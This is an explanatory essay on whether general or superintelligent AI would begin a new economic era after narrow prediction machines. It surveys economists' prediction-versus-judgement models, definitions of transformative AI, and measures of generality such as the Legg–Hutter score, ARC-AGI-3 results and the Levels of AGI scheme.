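# Would general or superintelligent AI begin a new era after narrow prediction systems?

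## What does it mean to say that general AI would begin a new era?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. Most of the machine learning that businesses adopted in the 2010s was built for single tasks. A bank might use one model to estimate which borrowers were likely to default, and a mail provider might use another to recognise spam, but neither model could do the other's job. Economists called such systems "prediction machines", since each lowers the cost of one kind of forecast and leaves the rest of the work to people. Many economists, AI researchers and governments now say that systems able to do most cognitive work would begin a new period in economic and social history. Others expect AI to have large effects, as electricity and the computer did, but over decades and without a break in how economies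 work.

### The claim and the older view

The clearest version of the claim comes from Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, economists who helped to build the older view of AI as a prediction tool. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* opens a volume of studies from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They write that AI has moved "from specialized prediction machines to potentially general-purpose cognitive systems", and that economists therefore need a new research agenda. They argue that human intelligence has always been a scarce input, and that if machines can reproduce it cheaply, something else will limit output and much of what economists know about wages, firms and growth may no longer apply. They are slightly inconsistent about the size of the change, which they call perhaps the most consequential since the Industrial Revolution and, elsewhere,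 perhaps the most significant so far in human experience.

The volume grew out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025, where the organisers asked contributors to suspend disbelief and assume that a very powerful AI already exists. One description they offered was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They take this to mean millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest human minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. That is much more than AGI. The introduction therefore makes one claim about language models that people already use and a stronger one about a machine that nobody has built, and evidence for the first does little to establish the second.

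The volume's predecessor, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019), began from much more modest assumptions. Its editors, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, invited economists to Toronto in September 2017 and asked them to imagine themselves in 1995, with the internet about to change one industry after another. They were comparing AI to the internet rather than to the Industrial Revolution. Most chapters treated AI as machine learning, and machine learning as prediction in the statistical sense, which means using information one has to produce information one lacks. On that view, people still supply judgement by deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The editors considered machines that equal or exceed human intelligence, and several contributors discussed the consequences, but no chapter focused on them. Much of the evidence on jobs came from factory robots,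 because AI had not yet spread far enough for anyone to measure its effects.

Several of the same people wrote for both volumes, which makes the shift easy to see. In 2019 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb contributed a chapter on what happens when prediction becomes cheap; their chapter in the new book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, is called "Genius on Demand". The new book's contents list also shows Pascual Restrepo, who had studied robots and employment with Daron Acemoglu, writing on "Work and Growth in the AGI World", and Betsey Stevenson on what there is to fear in a "Post-AGI World". There is continuity too, since the 2019 volume closes with a talk in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubts that there is much people can do that computers will never do, and Agrawal read from that talk to open the 2025 conference.

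None of this is evidence that such machines are on their way. The authors assumed they would exist because the organisers asked them to, and the forecasts that Agrawal and colleagues cite come largely from the leaders of AI companies, who have a vested interest in the answer. The case for the agenda rests more on what is at stake than on how likely the machines are. Korinek argues in the NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his own research, that although the uncertainty is profound, the possible consequences are large enough that economists ought to work them out.

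By July 2026 the claim had become a public appeal. The three editors and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, organised the statement behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, sixteen Nobel laureates among them. Fortune (2026) gives its three points. AI may become radically more powerful within ten years; this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster; and economists, policymakers and technology leaders must start preparing now. The hedged verbs help to explain the length of the list. Someone who thinks the transformation unlikely can still sign, and a signature is a commitment to prepare, hardly a forecast. (Korinek, one of the organisers, was on leave at Anthropic at the time.)

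### Narrow and general machines

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a set of closely related tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, contrasts it with a "broadly capable" system, a single algorithm with a wide variety of uses. AGI is at the most general end of this range, though definitions differ on how general it must be. Some writers require it to manage any intellectual task a human can, which would rule out a machine that persistently fails at even one, while a definition that requires only "most cognitive tasks" would allow some failures. Superintelligence is a general system far more capable than humans at virtually all tasks and, on the strictest definition, more capable than large groups of experts.

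An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Agency and generality can vary separately. For example, a program that trades one kind of bond all day is a narrow agent. Economists care about agents because a machine that carries out a whole assignment can replace more labour than one that gives advice. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has modelled an economy of agents and an economy of narrow tools as two alternative futures.

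The term "general-purpose technology" also causes confusion, because "general" here refers to the range of uses, not the breadth of any single machine. Such a technology, like electricity, spreads through the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in the 2019 volume that machine learning was a general-purpose technology, and they meant the narrow systems of the time. AI could therefore have an effect on the scale of electricity without anyone building AGI.

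AI research began with general ambitions. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon soon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated the process. This worked for logic proofs and puzzles, but on problems closer to ordinary life the number of possible steps grew too fast for the program to search.

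Researchers then retreated to specialized tasks, where they did well. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Neither program could do anything outside its specialty. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recall the computer scientists' joke that AI is whatever machines cannot do yet, so chess became mere computer science once Deep Blue had won.

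People still confuse the distinction between narrow and general AI with one the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980. He used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things, and "weak AI" for the cautious view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle was asking whether a machine understands, not how wide a range of tasks it can do. Even if a machine took over every office job in the world, we might still not know whether it understands anything, and the answer would matter little to the economic claim.

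The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and military security. It caught on in the 2000s, after Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a name for the field's original aim, which most researchers had by then stopped discussing. The successes of the following decade did little at first to revive that aim. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, was a general method that worked for images, speech and translation, but each product still needed its own training data and did its own job. That changed with large language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous range of writing. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums when given a few examples in its input, without retraining for each task. It was still a prediction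 system, but people could use it for many kinds of work.

### Definitions by effect

Because "general" is hard to define, some writers define advanced AI by its effect on the world rather than by its design. The best-known such definition is in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), which explained the priorities of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a short note stressing that this would be an extreme change, much larger than what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

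Karnofsky also gave a longer definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It might be able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. Or AI-based surveillance, weapons or similar technologies could drive the transition. The jobs test is about what a machine *could* do, so an economy might meet it in a year when hardly any employer had changed anything, and Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. His fixed date is useful because the tasks people do change over time. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft of their research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out that this gives any test based on the share of human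 tasks a changing baseline. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did for a living in 1800, and people now do other things.

These definitions are attractive because they do not assume that the AI is general. Karnofsky's examples include systems that speed up a few important sciences but are poor at everything else. *Forecasting Transformative AI* sets its threshold at replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, and explicitly allows a large collection of narrow systems to meet it. Anyone who holds that *general* AI would begin a new era must therefore also explain why one broad machine should matter more than a collection of narrow ones.

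According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's published agenda defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is rounded to 1 per cent a year, productivity doubles in about 70 years, compared with 23 years at 3 per cent and 14 at 5 per cent. Such growth would be remarkable, but far below the more extreme forecasts. The 2024 draft also mentions a threshold of 30 per cent annual growth in output, at which the economy doubles in under three years. People who agree that transformative AI is coming can therefore expect very different rates of growth. The threshold also depends on the period used for the historical average. If that period reaches back before the Industrial Revolution, the average is close to zero,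 and even tripling it would mean very little growth.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) try to sort out the disagreement by distinguishing three levels of transformative AI. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Narrowly transformative AI brings such change to one important domain, as nuclear weapons did to war between great powers without altering how most people earned a living. Transformative AI has effects across most of economic and social life, comparable to those of electricity. Radically transformative AI brings change on the level of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They use the economic historian Joel Mokyr's comparison of the Industrial Revolution to a phase transition, after which the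 old parameters no longer hold and the system behaves differently.

Mokyr's description is useful because it distinguishes a new era from a decade of fast growth. American productivity growth rose sharply in the mid-1990s as firms adopted computers and the internet, but about ten years later it had fallen back. Computers changed many jobs in that time, but the long-run rate of growth stayed roughly the same.

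### Three senses of "new era"

When people say that AI will begin a new era, they may mean a new kind of machine, a new kind of economy or a new social order, and each claim needs its own evidence.

In the technical sense, the era begins when the kind of system changes. Evidence of this would be a single system that takes on unrelated and unfamiliar tasks without its developers rebuilding it for each, and that stays competent when a task differs from anything in its training. If developers have to collect new data and retrain for every field, or if performance collapses when a tester rewords the problem, the system is a collection of narrow skills that only appears general. How to measure generality is contested.

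In the economic sense, a new era would mean a change in what limits output and how fast output grows. A year or two of strong figures would be weak evidence, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the machines later make anyone more productive. Better evidence would be several years of productivity growth well above anything on record, across many industries, together with signs that skilled thinking was no longer the scarce input, such as firms paying less for expertise and more for energy, equipment and permits. Growth within the range of earlier technologies would count against a new era, but a few years of flat figures would not settle the question, because official statistics miss free digital services and many improvements in quality. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list indicators ranging from computing power to interest rates and the split of national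 income between workers and owners of capital, and they do not expect any one of them to show a sharp boundary.

Socially, general AI would begin a new era if it changed who does the work and who holds power. Signs of this would be that most adults no longer lived mainly on wages, that officials and managers had handed over decisions they used to make, or that control of the leading systems gave people power that voters and courts could not easily check. The change would also have to be hard to undo, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. If people changed jobs but still lived by working, under much the same institutions, the social order would have survived a large technical change, as it has before.

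A system could pass one of the three tests and fail another. Suppose a developer releases a system that handles insurance claims, contract law and software as well as experienced staff do, and learns a new field from its documents within a day. An insurer subscribes, but its claims procedure consists of fixed steps, written over many years so that ordinary employees would rarely meet a problem they could not solve. The regulator also wants a named person to approve each large payment. As a result, the staff end up using the system to edit their letters. If most firms behave like this one, the system passes the technical test but fails the economic one, because national productivity barely changes. The NBER volume predicts something similar. In the model of "genius on demand", as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, firms at first waste most of the new intelligence because managers are slow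 to change procedures designed to make do without it.

An economy that failed the test in 2026 might still pass it in 2040, because firms may need time to reorganize around the technology. Electric motors saved factories some energy from the start, but most of the productivity gain came from letting owners redesign their buildings and put them elsewhere. Believers in a new era cannot extend the deadline forever, though. If firms needed several decades to adapt, general AI would have entered the economy at about the same pace as the electric motor.

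## What does a prediction machine do, and what does it leave to people?

The older view of AI as a tool rests on an account of how people make decisions, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) formalized in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. A decision requires data, a prediction based on that data, judgement about the possible outcomes, and a way to act. Machine learning makes only the prediction cheaper. Prediction in their sense covers the present as well as the future, so a program that labels a card payment as fraudulent is predicting.

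In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *The Economics of AI* (2024), Ajay Agrawal explained that when prediction becomes cheap, people use more of it where they already used it and also turn other problems into prediction problems. He gave translation as an example. Students of Spanish learn rules and then exceptions, but engineers gave machines thousands of professionally translated documents and had them predict the Spanish translation of a new English sentence. He said engineers treated driving and the reading of medical images in much the same way.

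Cheap machine prediction lowers the value of its substitute, human forecasting, and raises the value of its complements, the data, judgement and action that people use together with a forecast. Agrawal's favourite precedent is accounting. Students once practised by adding up a page of numbers from the telephone book, and the spreadsheet made that skill nearly worthless. Accountants kept their jobs because they also decided what to add up and what to do with the answer. He expects the other professions to change in the same way, with machines predicting and people supplying judgement.

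### A lending decision

Suppose a bank earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 400 on each default, and one applicant in ten would default. If it lends to everybody, it earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 per applicant. If a machine identified every future defaulter, the bank could refuse them all and earn 0.9 × 100 = 90 per applicant. Perfect prediction is therefore worth 40 per applicant.

If each default instead costs 1,000, lending to everybody loses 10 per applicant, so without the machine the bank does best to lend to nobody and earn nothing. With perfect prediction it still earns 90. Prediction is therefore worth 90 instead of 40, although the applicants, the data and the forecasts are the same.

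Because real forecasts are imperfect, the bank also needs to know the payoffs to decide how to act on each one. If a repaid loan earns 100, lending to an applicant with a 15 per cent risk of default brings an expected profit of 25 when a default costs 400, and an expected loss of 65 when it costs 1,000. The bank should lend whenever the risk is below 100 ÷ (100 + the loss from a default), which is 20 per cent in the first case and about 9 per cent in the second. The machine predicts only the risk, so someone still has to work out how much a default would cost.

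Some of the work of finding a decision's payoffs is forecasting. A bank can estimate unpaid debt and legal fees from past defaults, much as it estimates the risk of default. But it cannot look up how much weight to give to a family losing its home, or to the resentment of honest customers it turned away. Agrawal and colleagues assume that finding payoffs takes human understanding and is not a prediction problem. That assumption fits the weighing of these harms much better than it fits the estimates of debt and legal fees.

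In their own example of card fraud, a bank that knows for certain whether a payment is fraudulent doesn't need to weigh costs carefully, because it approves the honest payments and refuses the others. If it is unsure, it has to compare the cost of refusing an honest customer with the cost of paying a thief. Similarly, a lender with a perfect prediction machine refuses anyone who would default, whether the default would cost it 400 or 1,000. Better prediction can therefore make judgement matter less, and working out when it does requires a model.

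### When better prediction raises the value of judgement

In the model, a safe action always pays S, while a risky one pays either R or r, with R > S > r. The world will be in one of two states. The decision maker does not know which state is coming or what the risky action would pay in each, and gives it a probability v of paying R in either state. Prediction reveals the state. Judgement reveals the risky action's payoff in a given state, but takes time. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that the risky action pays no more than the safe one on average, so vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S. They assume the same for someone who knows that the risky action pays R in only one of the states but not which state is coming.

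Suppose a firm can keep its present product and earn a certain 60, or launch a new one that will earn either 100 or nothing. The economy is equally likely to boom or slump, and the firm gives the new product an even chance of success in each case. Launching would earn 50 on average, so the firm keeps the old product. A perfect forecast of a boom would be worth nothing to the firm on its own, because the firm would still not know whether the new product would sell in a boom and would make the same choice.

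If the managers could work out the payoffs instantly but had no forecast, they would launch only if the product would succeed in both a boom and a slump. That happens a quarter of the time, and the average result is 70. If they also had a forecast, they would launch whenever the product suits the coming economy, which happens half the time. The average result would rise to 80, so prediction adds 10.

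Judgement usually takes time, though. Let λ be the managers' chance of working out the payoff for one state in any given period, and δ the fraction of value that survives a period's delay. By the time they have worked out one state, a payoff keeps on average a fraction q = λ ÷ (1 − (1 − λ)δ) of its value. If they have an even chance of success in each period and each delay loses 10 per cent of the value, q is about 0.91. With a forecast, they study only the state that is coming and earn 80q. Without one, they can keep the old product, launch after finding one good state, or wait longer and study the other state as well. The results for this firm are as follows.

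| Value left after judging one state (q) | Best result without prediction | Best result with prediction | Gain from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| 0.92 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 11.5 |
| 0.94 | 63.5 | 75.2 | 11.7 |
| 1.00 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

When judgement is very slow, the managers do not attempt it, so the forecast is useless to them. Over the middle range, prediction and judgement are complements, and an improvement in either raises the return to the other. When judgement is quick enough that q exceeds about 0.94, they become substitutes. The managers can then study both states in advance, so a forecast mostly saves them work they could have done anyway, and better prediction lowers the return to better judgement. Agrawal and colleagues prove this in general, but in their own summary they say only that the two are complements as long as judgement is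 not too difficult, which correctly excludes slow judgement but omits the substitution that occurs when judgement is quick.

Other versions of their model give different conditions. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), found that prediction and judgement are complements if the decision maker expects similar payoffs in the two states before thinking about them, and substitutes if the expected payoffs are far apart. It found no steady relationship between improvements in prediction and the value of judgement. In slides of the same title, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) distinguished between judgement that uncovers hidden opportunities and judgement that uncovers hidden costs. Without a machine, the decision maker plays safe, so judgement changes the decision only if it uncovers an opportunity. With a good machine, the risky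 action becomes the default, and judgement matters only if it uncovers a cost. Better prediction therefore makes it less valuable to look for opportunities and more valuable to look for costs.

They applied this to radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that it was no longer worth teaching. The safe action is an invasive examination that settles whether a patient has cancer, and the risky one is to wait. As machines get better at reading scans, doctors can wait more often, and the valuable skill is recognising the patients for whom waiting would be a mistake. The 2019 chapter leaves open whether that skill would come from the radiologist or from a doctor who treats the patient later. So cheaper prediction tends to make judgement more valuable, with known exceptions, and even when it does, the people who gain may not be those whose forecasts the machine replaced.

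Machines can also apply judgements that people have already made. A self-driving car works because someone has decided what it should do in each situation it may recognise. The chapter speculates about how firms would divide work on this basis. Machines would handle common situations, where people already know the right response, and situations that nobody can forecast, where the best response is a fixed default that is easy to program. People would handle the situations in between, which the machine can recognise but which are too rare for anyone to have settled on a response. Better prediction increases the number of these situations, which creates work for people. It also gives the firm a record of their decisions, and with enough records the firm may be able to program the response and no longer need people to decide.

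### What economists said about general AI, 2017–2019

The prediction view was not meant as a theory of AGI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), who developed it, called AGI "still-speculative" in *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* and set it aside, though they accepted that a computer able to do what people do would have an extraordinary effect on the economy. They reported some guesses from a Toronto conference in October 2017. Ben Goertzel expected AGI in seven years, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by trial and reward, gave 2040 as his median, and Gary Marcus, a sceptic, said 30 to 70 years. Many others said never. The three economists also conceded that if AGI were imminent, the history of earlier general-purpose technologies would probably be a poor guide to its effects. They therefore limited their view to AI short of AGI, and those who now expect a new era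 claim that AI is about to pass that limit.

In his *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), Daniel Kahneman saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do, since he regarded the brain as a computer made of meat. He also saw no reason to reserve judgement, the weighing of outcomes, for people. He argued that people are noisy, giving different answers to the same question on different days, and that a program could learn what someone wants by observing their choices and then choose more consistently on their behalf. He cited research in which a simple equation, fitted to predict each clinician's judgements, forecast the actual outcomes better than the clinicians did.

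The clinicians were making forecasts, however, which researchers could check against what later happened. Payoffs are harder to check. If a program gives a borrower's ruin a different weight than a banker does, no later event will show which weight was right. Kahneman's argument is strongest where people know roughly what they want but apply it inconsistently, which is probably true of much of the judgement in ordinary office work.

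Another speaker, the economist Patrick Francois, thought that people would keep a role even if machines became better at everything, according to Agrawal and colleagues' introduction to the 2019 volume. He found the scientists' case for such machines compelling. But he argued that someone would still have to tell them what to optimise, and that this work would be close to politics because people disagree about what the goals should be.

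Wim Naudé (2019), in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, was much more doubtful that such machines were coming. He concluded that narrow AI was unlikely to lead to AGI, which still seemed remote. He argued that each new problem needed its own data and special-purpose code, and that scientists could not copy a brain they did not understand. He also thought deep learning was running into decreasing returns, since it used some 300,000 times more computing power in 2018 than in 2012, and that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be on the way. That forecast failed. Developers put far more computing power into language models, and in Agrawal's recollection even specialists were surprised at how good the models became as they grew. Nor did these models need new data for each problem, at least for work with text, as GPT-3 had shown. This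 does not mean that they lead to AGI, but Naudé's reasons for doubting it are now much weaker.

In *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?*, a review of the three economists' book *Prediction Machines*, Laurence Kotlikoff (2019) complained that they had misdescribed AI and underrated it. He pointed out that early satellite navigation calculated the shortest route without predicting anything, and that automatic checkouts and phone payments might change economies more than the fashionable applications would. The dispute is partly about words, since Kotlikoff defines AI to include calculating, storing and retrieving results, which would cover almost any computer program.

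Kotlikoff was more persuasive on jobs. The book proposed that an adult might ride on a self-driving school bus to stop the children fighting, and that a guard might travel with a convoy of automated trucks. Kotlikoff replied that monitors and drones could do both jobs, and that the authors had plainly struggled to think of things for people to do. He guessed that deep down they were as frightened as anyone because they could see AI's potential to automate virtually every job, though their published writing was much calmer.

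### Language models are prediction machines too

Kotlikoff thought the word "prediction" covered too little of AI. Since language models arrived, the word's breadth has been the greater difficulty. To write a reply with one of these models, a computer picks a token (a word or a piece of one) that the model rates as likely to come next, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Agrawal described ChatGPT this way in his interview. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) made the same point to managers in their Harvard Business Review article, *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, and warned that firms that forget it will make strategic mistakes.

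Knowing that a system works by prediction tells us little about how many kinds of work it can do. A spam filter predicts only whether an email is spam, but a model that predicts how *any* document continues must handle whatever the document is about. To continue a proof well, it must get the next step right, and to continue a project plan, it must put the tasks in an order that would work. Developers can also connect the model to other software. When the model produces a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model predicts the next step from there. Such a system can draft a report, plan a piece of work and carry it out, although every step comes from a prediction.

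After training a model to predict text, developers usually also reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic test. "Prediction" is therefore a fair name for the first stage of training and for the way the model produces its output, but it does not mean that a system is narrow. The three economists allowed for this possibility in 2019, when they declined to take a position on whether human intelligence is a form of prediction, as Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, maintains. If he is right, people are also prediction machines, which means that such machines can be very general.

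A definition this wide also makes the theory hard to test. By 2024 Agrawal was counting the invention of scientific hypotheses as prediction. A machine can estimate how likely each of millions of combinations of a field's known facts is to prove useful, then rank them. People used to attribute this work to creative genius. When his interviewer asked what this left for humans, he replied that there had been "zero advance in machines having judgment". Scientists still decide what is worth inventing and how serious a mistake would be.

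That may be true, but an economist could give the same reply after every advance by calling the newly automated task prediction and whatever remains judgement. The meaning of "judgement" has also broadened. In the formal model it meant finding the payoff of an action in a given state. In the 2024 article for managers it included knowing when and how to build and use AI, and Agrawal's accountants exercise it by choosing which questions to ask. A fair test would require specifying in advance a task that counts as judgement, so that everyone could see whether a machine had learned to do it.

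### What machines would have to take over

Cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable only while judgement stays scarce. The 2019 chapter assumes that it does. A footnote states that, so far as the results concern the comparative advantage of humans, only humans can judge. The main text justifies this by noting that AI then had no way, beyond simple experiments in closed settings, to work out values that reside in people. If a machine could work out those values quickly and cheaply, the firm with the new product would earn close to its full 80 without paying managers to think about it. Good judgement would be as useful as ever, but few people could earn a living from it, just as few now earn one by adding up columns of figures.

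The complement argument would fail only if machines could gather the data, carry out the action and estimate the payoffs well enough for firms to rely on them. AI agents already do some of the gathering and acting in work done on a computer, so the argument depends mostly on whether people are still needed to judge the payoffs.

Developers have also made a crude start on automating judgement. When they train a language model on people's ratings, they often fit a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer, then train the first to score well on it. This turns judging an answer into another prediction problem. In *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal that algorithms act as thought partners, helping people get closer to what they would choose with full information and after careful reflection.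 People would still make the choice, but the machine would do part of the thinking that leads up to it.

Some judgement cannot be handled this way because people have not yet worked out what they value. In a comment that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the economist Andrea Prat describes universities that use AI to select applicants. Past records can be used to predict who is likely to get high grades, but not whether admitting those people serves the university in the long run, because its leaders have not worked out what they want from their students. Even if a machine could predict exactly what those leaders would decide, it would have no right to decide for them.

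People could keep that kind of authority indefinitely, but few people are needed to exercise it. A single committee can set the cost of a default at 400 or 1,000 for every application the bank receives. The argument that prediction complements human judgment could therefore hold for the committee but fail for most of the loan officers.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have moved towards the question of who holds the judgement. In *From prediction to transformation* (2022), they argued that once predictions are extremely accurate, the right to decide will pass to wherever judgement is still needed, which may be a different person or organisation. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (June 2025), they accepted a far stronger premise, asking readers to imagine an island of millions of geniuses who are expert in everything that can be done on a computer and who work without rest for modest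 wages. Their chapter "Genius on Demand" belongs to the same line of work.

Even with the island, they expect judgement to determine who gains. Skilled call-centre agents used to stand out because they were better at predicting the best reply to a customer, and AI can give that ability to anyone. They cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices, with little effect on the most experienced. They expect AI to widen the gap between workers where the best stand out by their judgement. They now add that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgement remain scarce, a qualification missing from Agrawal's interview a year earlier. They do not say which forms people would lose first.

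## What makes a system general, and do the systems of 2026 qualify?

Language models do many kinds of work by prediction alone, so researchers cannot judge whether a machine is general by how it works and have to measure the breadth of what it can do. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), thinks breadth distinguishes language models from every earlier system, from the Perceptron of the 1950s to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. His comparison does not establish how broad a system must be to count as general.

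### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most ambitious answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the score of an agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, where an environment is any task or world that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

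The formula usually gives higher scores for breadth, but a specialist in a simple enough environment can still beat an all-rounder. Suppose there were only four environments, with complexities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. An all-rounder that earns 0.4 in each would score 0.4 × 15/32, or about 0.19. A specialist that earns the full 1 in the 5-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score only 0.03, but one that does the same in the 2-bit environment would score 0.25.

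The weights also make the score a poor guide to economic usefulness. A program that simulated a law office would be extremely long, so competence in a law office would add almost nothing to Υ. K also depends on the programming language used for the programs, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

Nobody can say what any current system would score, because no program can compute K in general. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a practical test based on the formula, which places an agent in automatically generated environments and adapts to its speed and level. The formula itself is mainly useful in theory. It ranks all possible agents, and Hutter described mathematically the agent that would get the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats that ideal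 agent as the end of a continuum that includes human-level AGI.

### Learning an unfamiliar task

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that most tests measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two programs play a game equally well, but one learned it in ten rounds and the other in ten million, he would call the first more intelligent.

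The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tests a version of this idea with ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan its moves. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July.

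OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize tested the same model both times but changed the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's move back to the game. The standard harness treats every company's model alike. The other harness preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, so Astra can continue its earlier reasoning instead of reconstructing it.

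The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, and ARC Prize uses it that way. The higher score is a better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Still, the 37-point gap shows how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the software built around it.

Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. That is efficient learning in Chollet's sense, except that the count includes only actions taken during the game. Under his definition, the practice Astra had in training would also count against it. ARC Prize itself warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

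### Comparisons with people

Other researchers measure machines against human performance. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known scheme, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. It separates narrow systems from general ones and ranks both kinds by performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and the higher levels are "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow.

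The grid lists ChatGPT as an emerging AGI and rates language models as competent only for a subset of tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) instead reports that the grid classed the chatbots of 2023 as competent narrow AI.

Astra is harder to place on the grid, because developers report the share of test questions a model gets right, while the grid ranks systems by the share of skilled people they would beat. OpenAI's figures for Astra, as AGI Society lists them, range from 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. A score of 41 per cent might be better than most office workers would get or worse than all of them. Astra is clearly above the emerging level at mathematics and programming, but these scores don't establish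 whether it is competent at *most* cognitive work, as the general column requires.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replaced the two columns with degrees. They grade generality from a single task up to the full range of human cognitive work, and separately grade an agent's autonomy, its effect on its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. A chess program ranks at the bottom for generality however well it plays. Today's language-model agents belong in the upper part of the range, but not at the top. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted a profile that regulators could use, and a narrow agent that acts on its own may concern a regulator more than a broad one that only answers questions.

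*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues give each system a single score out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. They took the abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. Both got zero for storing long-term memories because neither could keep what it had learned from one conversation to the next.

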